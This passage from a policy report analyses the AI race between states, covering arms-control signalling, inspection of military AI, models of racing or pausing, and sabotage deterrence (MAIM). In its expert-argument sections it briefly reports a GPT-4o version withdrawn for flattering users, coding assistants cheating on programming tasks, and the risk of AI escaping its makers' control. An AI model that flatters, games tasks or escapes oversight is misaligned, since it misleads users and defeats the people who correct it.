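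Baliga and Sjöström call the condition for this complete unravelling the multiplier condition. Everyone builds if, at every level of cost, the share of governments with costs below that level, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, is at least as large as the cost itself. In the example, 10 per cent of governments have a cost below 1 and the loss is 12, so a government whose cost is 1 faces an expected loss of 1.2 if it holds back, and it will build. If only 1 per cent had a cost below 1, its expected loss would be about 0.12, so it could safely hold back and the fear would spread no further. The unravelling also fails to start if one government's costs are public knowledge and high enough, so openness on one side may be enough to prevent it.

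Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talking helps, even though every government, peaceful or aggressive, wants its rival to stay unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Normal governments, for which arming is costly, send a conciliatory message. So do very tough governments, which hope to arm against a trusting rival. Governments in between, which care most about matching what their rival does, send an aggressive message. The two messages lead to the following decisions.

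| Messages | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Both conciliatory | Normal governments hold back, and very tough ones build |
| Both aggressive | Neither builds |
| One of each | Both build |

An aggressive message shows that the sender is only fairly tough, so two governments that send each other aggressive messages can both hold back. Conciliatory messages become more believable because fairly tough governments don't send them. If very tough governments are rare enough, talk reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

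This is fragile in practice because both sides have to interpret the messages the same way, and there is always another equilibrium in which both ignore what the other says. Hegseth may have meant "speed wins" for voters or suppliers rather than for Beijing, and Chinese planners can't easily tell which. Talk also can't produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once.

### Steps that an aggressor would not take

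A government can reassure others more convincingly by giving something up. In Kydd's (2000) model in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, such gestures can build trust between trustworthy governments if those governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd used the model to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

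The condition matters because an expansionist state may have more to gain from being trusted. With the assurance payoffs, a security-seeking state that wins its rival's trust moves from a mutual race to mutual restraint, a gain of 2. An expansionist state with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs moves from a mutual race to racing alone, a gain of 4. If a gesture lowers either state's payoff by 1, both would make it, so the rival learns nothing from it. A gesture that lowers either state's payoff by 3 is a worse signal, because only the expansionist would make it. To identify a security-seeking state, the gesture has to lower an expansionist's payoff by more. For example, if withdrawing an invasion force lowers a security-seeking state's payoff by 1 but an expansionist's by 5, because the expansionist gives up a planned conquest, only the security-seeking state will withdraw.

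In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects he predicted. This is evidence that people can read such signals, though players in a laboratory are not responsible for a country's survival.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the invasion force. An expansionist state gives up little by publishing safety research. It gives up more by pausing the training of a new model, but a security-seeking state may give up just as much. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller considers a stronger step, with the United States deliberately leaving its AI facilities vulnerable to attack. He notes that private companies own most of these facilities and that leaving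 them vulnerable would make an attack harder to deter. He also warns that foreign governments tend to notice whatever confirms their existing suspicions, so restraint might not change many minds.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

A government that can't show its intentions can let its rival inspect it instead. Frequent inspections would shorten the detection lag and, in principle, remove the need for trust. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why governments so often refuse them. Inspectors who visit a base to look for forbidden weapons also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack.

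The repeated prisoner's dilemma roughly illustrates how these two requirements can conflict. With d = 0.9, inspectors deter cheating if they have at least an 11 per cent chance each year of catching it. Without inspections, a side would get 14 in total from openly breaking the agreement and 30 from keeping it. If each percentage point of detection also reveals secrets that add 0.8 to the total from breaking it, the inspecting side will keep the agreement as long as the chance of detection is no more than 20 per cent, so anything from 11 to 20 per cent works. If each point adds 2, the limit falls to 8 per cent, which is below the 11 per cent needed to deter cheating, so no level of inspection meets both requirements.

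Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, even over a weapon that would shift power quickly and decisively. Perfect inspection would expose cheating at once, so the victim would be no worse off than without an agreement.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of the conflict. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in arms talks between the world wars and during the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side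 could count without entering the other's territory. The three sets of cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspection could have prevented.

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. She argues that new doubts about a rival can make an agreement more likely. A government that is sure its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate, but if political upheaval in the rival country makes the government less sure, an agreement with strict inspection becomes worth the risk. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, doubt starts the race. The two results are compatible because the governments in that model mostly expect goodwill and have no way to inspect, while those in Vaynman's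 account start out expecting the worst and can demand inspections.

### Can anyone inspect AI?

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones and it is spreading through whole economies and armed forces. Either property is manageable alone. Nuclear technology has the first, so inspectors need to look closely, but a nuclear plant does only a few things, and inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Ships and aircraft also spread widely, but a warship is at least easy to tell from a freighter. An inspector checking an AI model might need its code, its training data and details of how the army uses it. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear one.

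They propose instead that governments make military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree that AI in weapons must carry a verifiable digital mark, run on distinct hardware or separate networks, and keep auditable records. Members would share advanced military AI only with countries that accepted the same rules, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does with nuclear exports. Political choices have separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

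Companies might join for commercial reasons. Certified wood sells for more, and some large retailers will not stock anything else. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also provide customs checks and other enforcement that companies could not afford alone. These precedents may not carry over well, because the chemical companies feared losing civilian trade, whereas a mark that applies only to weapons would mainly affect military sales. Since most private investment in AI has nothing to do with weapons, many companies could ignore the mark.

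A more serious problem is that a digital mark identifies only the systems whose owners choose to mark them. A state could cheat by marking some military models and running others unmarked in a commercial data centre. Finding those would require the same intrusive access that put AI in the dead zone. Separation would also be costly now that armed forces use commercial models such as Claude. The cartel would make military AI more visible, which might help governments agree on limits later, but it would not itself slow anyone down.

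Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposal can work only if no state can keep a secret lead for long, cheating brings only a limited advantage, and the first state to build highly capable general AI cannot eliminate its rivals. Nearly the same conditions make restraint possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The proposal is therefore weakest in the situation that most worries people who fear a decisive win. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that cartels work best when members have similar interests. It is doubtful that the United States and China do.

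Limiting the hardware may be more promising than marking the software. Coe and Vaynman point out that a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs is easier to inspect than a ban on assembling the bombs, because the production plants are large, few and slow. The biggest data centres are also few, and inspectors could count chips without reading a model's code. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI has such choke points, since DeepSeek produced competitive models despite American restrictions on chip exports, but Späth finds that a handful of suppliers still control the most advanced chips. Even if he is right, inspectors could not tell from a count of chips what the chips were computing. Negotiators would also have to keep lowering any limit, because better methods let a developer do more with the same number of chips.

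## Models, simulations and expert argument about the race to advanced AI

The games above are mostly about losing ground to a rival. A race to build advanced AI could also end with people losing control of the AI, which would harm both sides. Writers on this danger are usually concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people, or superintelligence, which would do it far better.

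### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first superintelligent system, and each decides how much of its capability to give up in order to take precautions. The team with the most capability left wins, and the less it gave up for precautions, the more likely its system is to cause a catastrophe.

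In a simple example, two teams each have a capability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is subtracted from its capability, and the team with the higher result wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system does not cause a catastrophe. A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins without a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The risk of catastrophe depends on what the teams know.

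| What each team knows | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 33 per cent |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42 per cent |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's takes full precautions, because capabilities are so spread out that cutting corners adds too little to its chance of winning. A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. When both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. If it is ahead by 0.2, any safety level above 0.2 would let a follower that takes no precautions overtake it, so it chooses 0.2 and accepts an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe.

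Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found the same pattern in their general model, and it complicates the case for openness. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a government can calm a race by revealing that building would cost it a great deal. But revealing how close it is to finishing may intensify the race.

### When a government would rather pause

In the example above, a catastrophe is no worse for a team than coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which it can be far worse. Two states, a leader and a follower, each decide whether to race or pause. The result depends on four quantities.

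| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Capability gap (Δ) | How far the leader is ahead, from 0 upwards |
| Winner's advantage (W) | From 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the loser gets nothing |
| Cost of uncontrolled AI (C) | How bad a catastrophe is, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
| Uncertainty (σ) | How far the result depends on luck rather than on the gap |

A state's safety level, s, is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs both states C, whoever caused it. If a state's chance of winning is w and its rival's safety level is r, its expected payoff is

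w[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − w)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50 per cent when the gap Δ is zero. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the racing level of 0.85.

Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. Comparing its payoffs from racing and pausing gives two thresholds. If its rival pauses, the state will pause too when

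C ≥ qW(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1

If its rival races, it will pause only when

C ≥ qsW(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1

Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. Racing against a paused rival raises a state's chance of winning to 82 per cent and is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so pausing is better once C is above 1.59. If the rival is racing, pausing is better only once C is above 8.86. The payoffs below show how these thresholds change the game.

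| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

With C at 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. With C at 2, it is an assurance game, in which a government should pause if it is at least 79 per cent confident that its rival will. That threshold falls to 48 per cent with C at 3 and 13 per cent with C at 6. With C at 10, each state does better to pause even if the other doesn't.

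So the dispute over which game describes the AI race is partly about C, which compares catastrophe with defeat. A government that regards subjection to its rival as no better than extinction has a C of zero and will race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, also covers both games in a single model. The model includes the returns from AI before AGI arrives and each state's beliefs about the costs and the timing.

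When one side is ahead, it has less to gain from racing and the follower has more. The next table shows which values of C produce each outcome, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Both race | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never | Above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | Never | Above 4.31 |
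| 0.2 | Below 1.35 | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four outcomes Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. Subversion appears only when the lead is about as large as the boost from racing, which is 0.15 here. A leader that is 0.2 ahead still has a 62 per cent chance of winning if it pauses and the follower races, so it can be careful. But the follower wins the other 38 per cent of the time with a risky system, so the chance of catastrophe is still about 6 per cent.

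Two changes make restraint easier for evenly matched rivals. If a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the thresholds fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because a state that cuts corners can no longer count on winning.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. According to Roussel and colleagues, median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, while an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. The model requires an estimate of how much danger a race would add compared with a pause, but most of the survey questions were about the long-run effects of AI.

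In the model, a more dangerous race makes a mutual pause easier to keep but makes pausing alone much harder. When the risk from a race rises from 5 to 30 per cent, the threshold for a mutual pause between level rivals falls from 2.93 to 0.58, while the threshold for pausing alone rises from 5.16 to 21.3. This happens because the model assumes that a state that takes twice the risk gets twice the boost in speed. Nobody has measured how much speed a state gains by taking more risk in real AI development, and some safety work may slow development very little.

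The model also favours pausing, because it assumes that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk. That describes slow and perfectly careful development better than a moratorium. If careful development still carried a 5 per cent risk, the lower threshold would rise from 1.59 to about 2.0. The parameter σ measures luck, because somebody always wins in the equations, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

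Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications. The model has only two states, and a third would probably leave less room for a pause. It also omits options between racing and pausing, such as doing more safety work without halting, though they expect these to be rational only in narrow circumstances. The race happens once and ends when one state wins. Each state is a single decision-maker, whereas a real governing party facing an election may prefer policies that are bad for the country in the long run.

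The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. This affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, which anyone can check, but it is a reason for care with the paper's further claim that a moratorium is becoming more likely because governments and the public increasingly fear loss of control. As evidence, the paper cites opinion polls, warnings by researchers, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, a declaration by 28 countries in November 2023 and an international network of AI safety institutes that governments agreed on in May 2024.

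All those government actions came before Donald Trump returned to office. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In the model, that amounts to believing that W is close to 1. A president who believes this would find a pause attractive only if he or she greatly feared loss of control.

### Sabotage as well as speed

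A state can also compete by slowing its rival down. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a series of games, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both economies would grow fastest if the two states cooperated, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. The competition worsens with each feature Root then adds: repeated play, the chance of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible.

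Repeated interaction usually encourages restraint, but in the last section's example it stopped helping once a year of cheating gave the cheater more than about a 9 per cent chance of lasting victory. If both sides expect a wonder weapon, they may well think the chance is higher.

Cooperation becomes possible only at the end of the series, when Root includes risks that both states share and that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of dangerous AI to others. A 2 per cent annual chance of disaster becomes 18 per cent over ten years, and a 5 per cent chance becomes 40 per cent.

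Root therefore agrees with Roussel and colleagues that a shared danger can make cooperation rational, but he has in mind cooperation only on non-proliferation, whereas the states Roussel and colleagues describe stop racing. Root's states could keep dangerous capabilities away from others while still competing with each other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

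### Would a faster race be safer?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger lies in the period before AGI arrives, when neither government knows what the other's systems can do. She expects this period to last another 15 to 30 years. Rivals can't count AI models as they count missiles, so each may assume the worst about the other. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar doubts led the United States and the Soviet Union into crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter wait for AGI would give both sides fewer chances to miscalculate.

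Kreps attaches the condition that each side must be able to roughly follow the other's progress from published test results, the size of its computing facilities or the energy they use. She also thinks AGI could make crises less dangerous. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and if two governments' forecasts agreed, they would be less likely to misread each other.

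Her argument depends mainly on the condition of openness, which speed alone doesn't produce. She concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma and that China might prefer secrecy. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests that openness could also reduce safety, because a government that can see its rival close behind may cut its own safety work. It is also unclear why the doubts should end when AGI arrives, since a government would still have to guess what its rival's AGI could do, and a wrong guess would be more dangerous.

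Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the race is dangerous because of its speed. He cites the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which each company says it may relax its safeguards if competitors do. He also cites shorter testing periods. Companies once held some new models back for many months of testing, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days to a few weeks. Better testing methods explain part of this, but Brundage points out that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding assistants continued to cheat on programming tasks.

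He expects competition to make four kinds of crisis more likely. The least familiar is a "flash war", named after the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading sent share prices plunging within minutes. Two automated defence systems could similarly escalate a conflict before any human understood what was happening. The others are a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme, a terrorist attack with AI-designed weapons, and loss of control of AI. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop hotlines and ideas such as mutual assured destruction, but the balance in AI can shift within weeks.

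Much of the disagreement comes from different timetables. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, Kreps's period of doubt will be short anyway, so there is no need to hurry through it. If Kreps is right, halving the wait from 30 years to 15 still leaves 15 years of doubt and gives less time to prepare.

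Brundage has the better evidence on the effects of competition. He can point to things companies have done, while the calming effects of shared simulations are still conjecture. However, most of his examples involve American companies competing with one another. They show that commercial pressure shortens testing, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing wouldn't necessarily lengthen it.

Brundage also sees some room for agreement on security, arguing that the United States and China might each want the other's best AI systems to be hard to steal, just as each would rather the other kept good control of its nuclear weapons. A thief might be a terrorist group or a reckless smaller state. However, better security would also increase the incentive to race, because a lead is worth more when it is harder to steal.

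### Could advanced AI end nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, who also built the model of the costs of anarchy, doubts that the winner would gain the decisive power that makes racing look worthwhile. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. He compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict with them to an auction, which goes to the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. By this reasoning, explosive economic growth would not let an AGI power safely invade another nuclear state.

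To escape this, a state would have to destroy nearly all its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Both tasks involve thousands of steps. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden launchers, and each attempt were independent, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each one. It couldn't rehearse the attack under real conditions, so it would have little reason to trust its estimate of these chances, however capable the system that produced it.

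The defender also has many cheap ways to make the attacker's task harder. Fearon mentions decoys, routes that commanders choose at random, and command systems disconnected from outside networks. The United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships that hunt them. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle warheads into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Some of these steps would themselves be dangerous. Fearon accepts that AI might weaken existing deterrents and set off a costly scramble to restore them.

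He expects AI to have more effect on conventional war, perhaps by improving China's ability to hit American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that better sensors and targeting would favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground. Commanders who couldn't tell whether hackers had got into their systems might also be slower to start a war. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological weapons, and about propaganda that destroys public trust. He thinks the United States and China could share an interest in preventing the first.

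If Fearon is right, the AI race could continue for a long time without giving either side a good opportunity to attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the opposite case, in which a state that automated AI research could turn a small lead into a very large one. It could then interfere with its rivals' AI programmes while building an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. This scenario doesn't have to begin with an attack on nuclear weapons, so Fearon's arguments about submarines and decoys don't fully apply to it. He would presumably reply that a state with nuclear weapons can still refuse demands that threaten its survival, as North Korea does, but that is less reassuring to a government that fears permanent inferiority as well as invasion.

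His argument also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, on which he says he has no considered view. The threat of retaliation restrains governments because they have cities to lose, but it would not restrain an AI system that had escaped its makers' control.

Rendall and colleagues object that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might hand launch decisions to machines, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because nobody can measure AI power reliably, two governments could also go to war, each expecting to win.

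### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller's chapter in the same collection is about such beliefs. He argues that the AI race will cause a war only if leaders come to want to attack and deterrence then fails to stop them. Other writers concentrate on the motive, but Mueller points out that states often have motives for war and seldom fight, because leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks. In his view, how fast AI advances matters less than what leaders think is about to happen.

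China's leaders might not want to attack even if the United States were about to build AGI. They might prefer to let the Americans take the lead and then copy them, expecting to put the technology to better use. In that case, sabotage would hurt China's own plans, and spying would be more useful. Mazarr, another RAND researcher, notes that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

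Small attacks are harder to deter than large ones. Everyone would know who had bombed a data centre, but a corrupted training run might look like an accident. Small attacks can also require few resources. If the potential gain is 50 times what the attacker puts in, an attack is worth trying even with a one-in-forty chance of success. Reducing the chance of success, the usual way to discourage an invasion, therefore does little to discourage a hacker.

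Mueller sorts the possible responses into three strategies. A state can protect its AI industry, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to its rival. Protection requires spending in advance, may slow AI progress, and can fail if it leaves one weak point. Threats cost less but have to be believable, and a government losing the race might willingly accept retaliation against its own AI industry in return for wrecking a better one. Old suspicions make reassurance harder, as does the possibility that a later government will behave differently. The strategies can also conflict. For example, sharing technology may reduce a rival's fear but improve its ability to attack.

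He recommends that the leader avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for it. That is difficult for Washington, because companies raising money have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and they shape public expectations more than the government does. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. A Chinese official who read that recommendation could reasonably conclude that Americans expected AGI to be decisive.

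Simulations might show how officials with such beliefs would behave. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of them to prepare policymakers, industry leaders, academics and foreign partners for disruption caused by AI. The number of simulations is therefore not evidence about how often a real race would end in war, particularly since their designers choose which crises the players face.

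### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the risk of attack could deter states from bidding for superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the world through AI, because it would know that its rivals would respond with preventive sabotage. They might begin by secretly spoiling its training runs and end by physically destroying its data centres. The wider plan also includes keeping advanced AI away from terrorists and staying competitive in the meantime.

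A working threat of sabotage would help sustain restraint. If sabotage defeated three out of four attempts at a lasting victory, the 9 per cent threshold in the repeated game would rise to about 37 per cent. The threat would work even between governments that didn't trust each other, which is its main attraction.

Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates objections that he and two RAND colleagues have made to the idea of attacking a rival's AI sites to stop its progress. They argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that moved quickly enough might also reach superintelligence first and use it to block the attack.

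These objections are stronger against bombing than against covert sabotage, which doesn't require hundreds of strikes. But covert sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, and a rival that knows how an attack would work can guard against it. Root found that two states may end up sabotaging each other anyway. That would be an ordinary part of their competition, and it might slow both without persuading either to stop.

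The lack of a clear threshold is the more serious weakness. Suppose each government has a 5 per cent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to break out. Over ten years, the chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 64 per cent. With an annual error rate of 1 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent. A mistake would not always lead to an attack, but MAIM depends on governments acting before it is too late, so they would have little time to check.

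Mazarr also rejects the comparison with the Cold War, because mutual assured destruction rested on weapons that would survive a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on each side being able and willing to attack first. In this report's terms, MAIM is meant to achieve arms-race stability but reduces crisis stability.

### Preparing for shocks instead of threatening them

Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would keep investing to avoid falling far behind, watch the other's progress closely, and use better cyber defence, protected infrastructure and disaster recovery plans to make its society harder to damage. If attacks could achieve little, neither side would need to fear them or be tempted to launch them.

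Mazarr's proposal depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. AI may become superhuman in some fields years before others, and a scientific discovery still has to pass tests and reach production before it brings any advantage. No single day would then decide the race. Mazarr expects a series of smaller shocks instead, such as a criminal's attempt to make a new pathogen or an AI system that causes damage on its own. Threatening to bomb another country's laboratories would not help with any of these. He accepts that leaders might feel differently if a single decisive threshold appeared, the possibility that worries IAPS.

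The promise not to attack is the weakest part, as Mazarr partly concedes when he says that promises alone will not be enough. An expansionist state would make it as readily as a security-seeking one, so, in Kydd's terms, a rival learns very little from it. Spending on resilience is more useful because it protects a country whatever its rival intends, and most of it gives the rival no reason to feel less safe.

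In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop answers to its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops. They say the strategy is not meant to win the race or restrict its pace.

Both proposals therefore aim to make a continuing race less likely to end in war, but they offer less protection against loss of control over AI. Mazarr proposes work on keeping AI systems under human direction, but also advises each side to keep up with the other. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the pressure to keep up leads teams to cut corners on safety.

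Resilience may also make a later agreement to slow down harder to reach. Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry so that one attack can't destroy it. A country that did this with its data centres would be safer from sabotage, but inspectors would find it harder to count its chips.

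## Statistical studies of arms races and war

Mazarr and the advocates of sabotage disagree about what would keep a long AI race peaceful, and no such race has yet ended. Many older arms races have, some of them in war, but people draw opposite lessons from the best-known cases. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* recounts that Edward Grey declared in 1914 that the arms race had made war "inevitable", and that the peacemakers of 1919 agreed with him. The 1930s then seemed to prove him wrong, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Two cases can't settle the matter, so researchers have looked for patterns across many arms races.

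### Huntington's thirteen races

Huntington listed thirteen arms races that began between 1840 and 1946. He concluded from them that war is more likely early in a race than late, and that a race in quantity is more likely than a race in quality to come to a definite end, whether in war, an arms agreement or victory for one side.

Huntington expected danger early in a race because of how the rival might respond. When one state starts to build, a rival that doubts it can keep up may launch a preventive attack. If the rival instead does nothing for years and then rushes to catch up, the state that started the race may fight to keep its gains. If the race survives these early dangers, each side comes to expect the other's regular increases, and Huntington thought this regularity had a calming effect.

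The editor who reprinted Huntington's essay in 1987 added a table of how each arms race had ended. The five that ended in war lasted about five years on average, the three that ended in arms control about eleven, and the four that petered out about twenty. The race between the United States and the Soviet Union was still going on.

If the yearly chances of war and of a peaceful ending had both stayed constant, races that ended in war would have lasted as long on average as those that ended peacefully, even though war cuts a race short. The races that ended in war were shorter, which suggests that at least one of these chances changed as the races went on. The danger of war may have stayed the same while peaceful endings took longer to come about, because a state needs years to accept that it can't win.

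A bigger problem is that four of the five wars were parts of the Second World War. Up to 1958, the first seven years of the thirteen races added up to 82 years and included five wars, while their later years added up to 69 and included none. If the risk of war were constant, the chance of no war in the later years would be under 2 per cent counting five separate wars, but about 19 per cent counting only two. Even these figures favour Huntington, because the longest race that ended in war lasted seven years, so a seven-year cutoff guarantees that no war falls after it. The list also treats the naval race between Britain and Germany as ending peacefully in 1912, two years before they went to war.

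The evidence comparing races in quantity with races in quality is similar. In the editor's table, four of the six races purely in quantity ended in war, compared with one of the seven that involved new kinds of weapons. If the races were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. But they were not all independent, because three of the four wars that followed races in quantity were again parts of the Second World War.

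The editor also suggested that the pattern arises because a government that seriously expects war soon wants more of the weapons it already has, while one that expects years of peace has time for research. Huntington himself comes close to this explanation when he writes that a state which stopped innovating and began multiplying its existing weapons would be showing fairly clearly that it meant to go to war. If this explanation is right, the plan for war causes the race in quantity, and persuading the state to race in quality instead would not necessarily make war less likely.

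### How often disputes became wars

Later researchers wanted more cases, so they counted disputes instead of arms races. They defined a dispute as a confrontation in which at least one state threatens, displays or uses military force. They asked whether disputes that followed an arms race turned into wars more often than other disputes.

In a 1979 study of disputes between great powers, Michael Wallace found that 23 of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with only 3 of the 71 other disputes. He concluded that arms races were at the very least an important early warning of war.

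Critics objected to how Wallace identified a race. He multiplied the two rivals' rates of military growth together, intending the score to be high only when both were arming fast. But a state growing at 25 per cent a year and a rival growing at an ordinary 4 per cent get the same score, 100, as two states that each grow at 10 per cent. His method could therefore count a one-sided build-up as a race. He also split the world wars into separate wars between pairs of states. If three powers fight three others, this counts as nine wars instead of one, and the causes of the nine are hardly independent.

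In a 1983 study, Paul Diehl recoded the disputes for 1816 to 1970. He counted an arms race only when both sides were building up, and he changed how he counted the disputes. With these changes, the link nearly vanished. Susan Sample combined the rival measures and sets of disputes in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), and found a positive and statistically significant link whichever she used. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table gives one count from each study, and Sample's uses Diehl's measure of a race.

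| Study | Wars after a race | Wars without a race | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 disputes (82 per cent) | 3 of 71 (4 per cent) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23 per cent) | 9 of 73 (12 per cent) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26 per cent) | 17 of 204 (8 per cent) | 3.2 |

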